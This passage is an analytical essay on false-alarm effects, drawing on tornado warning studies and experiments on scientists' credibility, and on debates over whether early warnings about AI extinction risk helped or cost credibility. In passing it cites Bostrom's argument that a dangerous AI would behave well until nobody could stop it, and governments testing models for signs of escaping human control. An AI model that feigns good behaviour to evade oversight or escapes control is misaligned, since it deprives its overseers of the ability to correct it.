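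Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used that variation to study American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people where the false-alarm ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. This is probably the best evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths, but it is indirect because the study counted casualties and did not observe whether people ignored warnings. It also suggests that people respond less after false alarms, whereas in the fable nobody comes at all.

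In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done, each within about a month of a storm or warning in their county. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The estimate implies that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of acting by about 18 percent. The researchers rightly urged significant caution, because only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part, and the interviews covered just 17 events, so a few unusual counties could have produced the pattern.

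A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of more than 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they had taken action after a tornado alert. The survey relied on people's memories of events that could be much older than a month, which may have hidden a small effect. Trainor and colleagues report that research on hurricanes and floods has also mostly found no cry-wolf effect.

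### The false alarms people remember

Both surveys found that people greatly underestimate how often warnings are false alarms. In the southeastern survey, respondents guessed 39 percent on average, while the actual rate in their counties averaged about 87 percent, and the guesses did not correlate with the actual rates. In the telephone interviews, 65 percent of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. Nobody tells the public afterwards that a warning was a false alarm, so people have to judge from what they happen to notice.

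People's beliefs about a warning system's record may matter more than the record itself. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, analyzed a large regional survey. A 2013 conference version describes the survey as covering 4,006 people in tornado-prone areas. Those who thought the warning system made many errors had less trust in the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings. People with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning.

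This is the closest any of the tornado studies comes to measuring credibility. But the influence may run the other way, since people who already distrust an agency may be quicker to notice its mistakes. The researchers also counted missed tornadoes as errors, and these reduced trust too, so a forecaster who withholds warnings to avoid false alarms also risks losing the public's trust.

Other results on perceived false alarms conflict. In the telephone interviews, people's impressions of the false-alarm rate did not predict what they did. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, but their own survey found the opposite. The odds of acting were almost 1 percent higher for each extra percentage point in a person's estimate of the false-alarm rate. This may be because people who follow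 the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

People do not seem to resent most false alarms. Respondents in the southeastern survey said they felt more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning itself, and no more anger. About 58 percent agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, although 44 percent said they would be more critical of it.

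How people react to a false alarm may depend on why they think the warning failed. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about a storm that then weakened or turned away. Another 35 percent described a warning issued without good reason, and some of them said forecasters had lied. However, people's definitions did not predict whether they took shelter. The distinction between reasonable and unfounded warnings fits the history of recombinant DNA, where scientists who had been open about their uncertainty kept their standing.

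### Adding a probability

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied false alarms in the laboratory, where they could control how often they occurred, in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. In the experiment, 354 psychology students played the role of a company that keeps roads free of ice. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they did not and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty.

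Salting is worthwhile in this game whenever the chance of freezing is above one in five, because a one-in-five chance of losing $5,000 costs $1,000 on average. A company that follows this rule will often salt when no freeze comes. Some students got advice from a computer program that used the rule, and 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64 percent). Others got advice from a more cautious version, and 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms (68 percent).

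Students with the more cautious program trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included* (2015). LeClerc and Joslyn considered this the first significant cry-wolf effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, though only a moderate one. The cautious program gave eleven extra warnings, nine of them false, so the students may have been reacting to a run of weak warnings rather than to the overall rate, where the difference between 64 and 68 percent seems too small to notice.

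Making the program slightly less cautious than the one-in-five rule did not significantly improve compliance or decisions. Telling students the probability of freezing along with the advice improved both. A probability makes a forecast look less wrong when no ice forms and lets people decide how much risk to accept.

As in the game, a warning about a larger danger can be worth heeding even if it is probably a false alarm, provided the possible loss is far greater than the cost of preventing it. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone is a warning of this kind. But nobody can check this estimate against earlier cases, the way the students could check the forecasts against the weather each night. The students also knew exactly what the salt cost, whereas governments disagree about how much slowing AI down would cost, and many think it would cost a great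 deal.

### Does advocacy cost scientists credibility?

Carl Sagan's critics objected to his policy proposals as well as his predictions. Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear losing the public's trust. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher and colleagues, 2017) reports a national survey experiment that tested this fear. According to E Magazine's *Why Scientists Should Speak Out*, more than 1,200 people each read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional scientist and rated his credibility.

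Wilson reported in the most neutral post that carbon dioxide levels were rising. In others he described the risks of climate change, weighed the pros and cons of two policies, or called for action without saying what kind. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that he endorsed a specific policy in each of the last two, limiting emissions from power plants in one and building more nuclear plants in the other. Only the nuclear post hurt his credibility, and Eos describes the drop as slight.

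So advocacy alone did not reduce Wilson's credibility, and neither did naming a policy, since the post about emission limits was just as specific. According to IFLScience, the researchers suggested that some people wrongly believe nuclear power is a major cause of climate change, so a scientist who recommends it would seem to them not to know the subject. Or perhaps people disliked the policy. Conservatives generally rated Wilson lower than liberals did, so he would have had less credibility with some legislators whatever he posted.

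The result is encouraging for researchers who ask governments to act on AI, but it comes from a single post by a stranger. Wilson had no failed predictions and no opponents to answer him, and most of his posts were not especially alarming. In a commentary on the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but said scientists should not take them as "a green light" to say anything without considering the consequences. Nobody seems to have run the same test with AI policies. A researcher who asks for safety testing might lose no credibility, while one who proposes airstrikes on data centers, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did, might lose much more than Wilson did over nuclear power.

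### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

A common complaint about the 2023 wave was that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and published their plans in advance, which made it harder to cherry-pick results. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits.

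The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. People were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the complaint as a claim about public opinion, and the October 2026 poll also counts against it.

But some critics were concerned about distracting policymakers rather than the public. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* objected that company executives were dominating decisions about regulation. People can worry about two things at once, but legislatures have a limited number of days for hearings and ministers can take only so many meetings. An experiment on readers cannot show whether discussing extinction takes up time that officials would otherwise have spent on discrimination or fraud.

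### Before and after a news story

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, tested real news items in April 2023. It recruited 350 Americans online and assigned 50 to each of seven articles and videos. Participants answered the same questions before and after, including a request to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century.

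Average concern rose after every item, by between 0.7 points for a Fox News video and 1.5 points for items from CNN and *The Economist*, on a scale from 0 to 10. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, probably the most alarming of the seven, raised people's average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item. Another *Time* article, co-written by the Observatory's director, raised it by only about 4 points.

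The study had no control group who read about something else. People who have just read an article about AI and extinction are likely to name AI when asked the same question again minutes later, if only because they can guess what the researchers are looking for. The increases may therefore show little more than that people paid attention. The Observatory also concluded that trusted outlets have more influence, since about half the readers of *The Economist* became more aware of the danger, compared with about 30 percent for the two Fox items. That is a difference of roughly ten people in groups of 50, and the items differed in content as well as publisher.

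The answers people gave before reading anything are more informative. In December 2022, in an earlier round of the study, 6.9 percent named AI as a possible cause of extinction. By April 2023, after months of news about ChatGPT and the letter calling for a pause, 12.3 percent did. The Observatory reported this as growth of 178 percent, but the correct figure is 78 percent. The increase suggests that the 2023 wave of attention made the danger more salient, although about seven in eight people still did not name it.

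### Experts who read the arguments

Officials get much of their view of AI from experts, so it matters whether alarming texts persuade or annoy those experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, mostly academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four texts, assigned at random.

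The four texts were an explanation of the risks by Stuart Russell, the textbook author; a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee; an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, largely about other technologies; and a *Wired* article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. After reading, the experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. One participant, asked what was wrong with the assigned reading, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

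Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The survey is evidence against the idea that one dramatic text makes experts much more hostile, but it gives no more support to the hope that one will convert them.

Before reading anything, 43 percent of the experts agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some must have agreed with both. Experts can evidently think the warnings are exaggerated and still believe the subject deserves serious work, much as the White House committee did in 2016.

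In Field's study, experts who were less familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety tended to be less concerned. Field suspects that many of them know the danger mainly through "cartoonish" versions such as the *Terminator* films. If so, the headlines of 2012 may have done some lasting harm by giving experts a weak version of the argument to reject. But the correlation was modest, and the sample included safety researchers, who probably learned the ideas because they were already worried.

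### From one hour to several decades

A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and people in some counties receive several a year. About a quarter of the warnings come true, so people know that tornadoes are real. A warning about extinction from AI may remain unresolved for decades. We therefore cannot infer from the tornado studies whether, or how quickly, trust declines when a single warning stays unresolved for ten years.

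The finding most likely to apply to AI risk is that people's impressions of how often alarms were false are only loosely related to the actual record. Memories of the 1975 cooling story and of GPT-2 were just as unreliable. AI warnings don't produce results within hours that could correct these impressions, so people could overestimate or underestimate false alarms about AI by more than they do for tornadoes.

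Part of the benefit of stating a probability should carry over to warnings about AI risk. If journalists print the number, it can stop people from reading "might" as "will", though it cannot help them check a forecast of extinction.

None of these studies questioned legislators or followed anyone for years, and legislators may react differently to false alarms. A family that takes shelter unnecessarily loses half an hour, while a legislator who votes for an unnecessary law may anger an industry and lose an election. Legislators' opponents also quote old statements at hearings, as Tom DeLay and James Inhofe did, so legislators may be reminded of failed warnings that ordinary people have long forgotten. Researchers could ask the same members of Congress or Parliament every few years which groups they trust on AI, and why, but nobody seems to have started such a survey.

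## The arguments over whether early alarm was a net gain

Nobody has tracked legislators' trust over time, so people who argue about early alarm have to reason from likely causes and effects. They also tend not to say what they are comparing it with. Early alarm was a net gain only if it left the world better off than a realistic alternative would have. The same people could have given the same warnings quietly to officials and other researchers, or waited until they had better evidence. Lasting silence is not a realistic alternative, because somebody would have raised the subject eventually.

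### What quieter or later warnings would have lost

People who defend early alarm usually argue first that it brought in researchers and money. Even Gary Marcus, who thinks the alarm has done more harm than good, estimates in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people who fear extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, if not more. But some of their early money and recruits came through quiet persuasion, as with Tallinn, Musk and the sober letter of January 2015. Waiting would have done more harm, since it takes years to train researchers in a new field.

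Publicity has a clearer advantage in making the subject acceptable to discuss. A private briefing can convince a minister that a danger is real, but only earlier public discussion can protect the minister from ridicule for mentioning it. Reporters at the White House laughed about human extinction in 2023, and Ted Cruz could discuss it on daytime television in 2026, though better AI may have changed attitudes as much as repeated discussion did.

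Institutions also take time to set up. The Cambridge center got its first postdoctoral researchers almost three years after it was announced. When Claude Mythos Preview alarmed the Trump administration, officials already had a testing body. Without the earlier warnings, they might have had to create one from scratch. Quiet work might also have built some of these institutions, as the Future of Life Institute's two years of unpublicized lobbying in Brussels suggest.

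### How many false alarms a wolf is worth

Katja Grace, who found the misread column in the 2012 study of AI forecasts, thinks people are too afraid of raising a false alarm. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as running to the pasture for nothing, it is worth putting up with up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. A sensible person warns while the chance of disaster is still low, so most sensible warnings should turn out to be false alarms.

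One reader replied that the shepherd's neighbors also have to decide whether an alarm is worth answering. A wolf might be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm for the shepherd but only ten times as bad for the neighbors. The neighbors should then stop coming when fewer than one alarm in ten is real, even if the shepherd is right to keep calling, so nobody will come when there is a wolf. Something similar may happen with AI. A person who worries about everyone who might ever live will accept many more false alarms than a governor whose state is home to most of the leading AI companies.

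Listeners can also lose trust faster than they should. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 milligrams of an untested drug, then 250, then 500. The patient takes each dose and is fine, concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams despite another warning and dies. The earlier warnings were not failed predictions, because the doctor said only that the next dose might be the dangerous one. Alexander thinks warnings about ever more powerful AI models are similar. He does not excuse someone who predicts before every election that the winners will abolish democracy, since that danger does not grow with each election.

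The higher the probability of disaster someone gives, the more trust they should lose when it doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks two people are equally likely to be right, one who sees a 2 percent chance of disaster each time and one who sees none. Alexander calculates that after three safe occasions, the listener should still give the first person a 48.5 percent chance of being right. Someone who had said 98 percent should lose nearly all credibility after one safe occasion.

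This reasoning could excuse any number of alarms, because a person who always says "2 percent" can almost never be shown to be wrong. Grace accepts that this is a problem and proposes collecting and scoring people's forecasts instead of mocking every danger that doesn't materialize.

### Did the alarm enrich the AI companies?

Marcus published his post two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He defended Coxon against personal attacks, but argued that a decade of talk about doom had mainly made the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful. He wrote that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone warns that AI will kill everyone. He considers the concentration of power in these companies highly dangerous in itself.

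Others made similar arguments that autumn. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings advertised how powerful the technology was. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that a machine able to destroy everyone also looks worth a huge share of society's resources.

Marcus is right only if investors take a warning about extinction as a sign of power and invest money they would otherwise have kept. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, called the possibility of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". But investors can be undeterred by a warning without being attracted by it. They also had an ordinary reason to be keen, because OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped.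 Almost everyone underestimated it*.

The best evidence for Marcus's argument is OpenAI, which its founders started partly because they feared what someone else might build. But they had been reading Bostrom and talking to researchers, so quieter warnings might well have led them to start the same company.

Some critics go further and suspect that the companies promote the fear to sell their products or keep out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is a good reply about motives, but it does not answer Marcus, because a sincere warning can also enrich a company.

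Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had a related worry. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky (2023) advised AI companies to avoid hype and publish fewer impressive demonstrations. He feared that people would readily grasp that AI is "powerful and scary" and decide to build it before someone else did, but might miss the harder idea that AI could turn on whoever built it, which is a reason for everyone to slow down. He called this his best guess and did not think the matter was clear-cut. His wife owned shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so the advice ran against his family's financial interest, although he had joined Anthropic by July 2025, when 80,000 Hours recorded the interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

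Sam Altman reacted this way in 2015, when he went from warning about superhuman AI to helping found OpenAI. Politicians who answer warnings about AI by pointing to China are less clear examples, because they would probably want to beat China even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Karnofsky himself did not conclude that raising awareness had been a mistake. He imagined that almost nobody would be working on the danger without it.

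Marcus also warns the public about AI. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and does not trust the companies to regulate themselves. In 2023 he signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). His 2026 post lists the pause letter among the doomers' publicity successes. He seems to be comparing what happened with a world in which people had warned just as loudly about nearer dangers. Such warnings might have attracted less investment, but they would also have given governments less reason to test models for signs of escaping human control.

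### The distraction argument, step by step

Many of the same critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this argument out as two premises. According to the first, the talk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives who favor self-regulation dominate the debate.
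- It helps companies steer the discussion toward the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have increased both investment and fear. They also accept that executives are prominent in the AI policy debate. But executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks.

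Some observers find little evidence that companies steer discussion toward future dangers. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be hard to reconcile with a desire to publicize those risks. Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047.

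The second premise is also doubtful, because more attention to one danger need not mean less for another. Hoes and Gilardi found no such trade-off among ordinary readers in their experiments. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but allow that there may be some distraction. For example, a regulator who worries about bias might start by cleaning up companies' training data, which might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

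Their analysis is more convincing about main causes than about smaller ones. ChatGPT may explain most of the investment, but talk of extinction could still have added a little. Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper also cannot rule out that SB 1047 used up time California's legislators would have spent on something else, though proponents of the distraction argument have not measured that either.

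### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Suppose a threat has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100 units, so the expected loss is 10. If the government heeds a warning, the expected loss is halved, which saves 5. The government has only a 40 percent chance of heeding it, so the warning saves 2 on average. Giving the warning causes a loss of 1, so the net gain is 1.

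There is a 90 percent chance that no disaster follows the first alarm. Suppose a second threat then appears, with a 50 percent chance of causing the same loss of 100. The expected loss is now 50, and heeding a warning would reduce it by 25. If the first alarm has cut the chance that the government listens from 40 to 30 percent, the second warning is worth 2.5 less. The chance of reaching this point is 90 percent, so the expected reduction is 2.25. Subtracting that from the first alarm's gain of 1 leaves a net loss of 1.25.

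If the first warning instead raises the chance that the government listens from 40 to 50 percent, the same 2.25 is a benefit and the net gain is 3.25. So the answer depends mostly on how the first warning affects the response to the second. A fall of about 4.4 percentage points in that chance would cancel the original gain, and nobody has data on legislators precise enough to show a change that small.

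Alexander's reasoning about trust suggests how large the fall should be. A listener who was evenly split between putting the danger at 10 percent and at zero should, after it has passed, still give the person who warned a 47 percent chance of having been right. If the government's willingness to listen fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 40 to about 38 percent, and the early warning would keep about half of its gain. Real listeners may react more strongly, especially if a newspaper left out the "10 percent".

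The case for saving credibility also depends on the second threat being more likely than the first. If the second threat also had only a 10 percent chance, the early warning would be worth giving even if willingness to listen fell to 30 percent. People who advise waiting therefore assume that a clearer danger will come later and leave enough time to act. Bostrom's argument that a dangerous AI would behave well until nobody could stop it is a reason to doubt this.

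The calculation leaves out the researchers and institutions that an early warning might produce, which would make the warning more valuable. It also leaves out Marcus's objection that the alarm makes the danger more likely. The original gain would disappear if the warning raised the chance of the first threat from 10 to 11.25 percent, even if we ignore the second threat.

### Were the earlier warnings false?

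A warning should reduce credibility only if it was wrong, and the earlier warnings about AI made two separate claims. One was that AI would become very powerful, perhaps soon, and the other was that it might then kill everyone.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress, which is roughly what Grace recommends for the first claim. He found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) were furthest off, and AI experts also underestimated the pace. The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

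AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. By that September it had solved 94 percent. In a large survey in December 2024, the typical AI researcher expected AI to first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, and Marcus had called it "pure fantasy".

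Shorter forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the typical forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent on FrontierMath, close to the actual 40.7 percent, and that the typical forecast was clearly too low on only one test. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress is therefore too strong for that year, but neither set of results suggests that the people warning about powerful AI had exaggerated its progress.

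None of this tests the second claim. Todd scored abilities and revenue, not danger, and AI could become extremely capable without harming anyone. A skeptic could argue that each stronger model released without a catastrophe is mild evidence of safety. Bostrom's argument implies that such evidence counts for little, which may be true but also makes his theory very hard to check.

Officials may not distinguish the two claims from each other, or from forecasts about something else. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, used Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists' jobs to argue against the new warnings. Hinton has admitted that mistake. But he also once expected much slower progress toward smarter-than-human AI, so he has been wrong in both directions.

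The scenario *AI 2027* may get the same treatment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the progress they could measure was running at about 65 percent of their scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made. At the 65 percent pace, its final rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, so an official who remembers only the title could call it a false alarm in January 2028.
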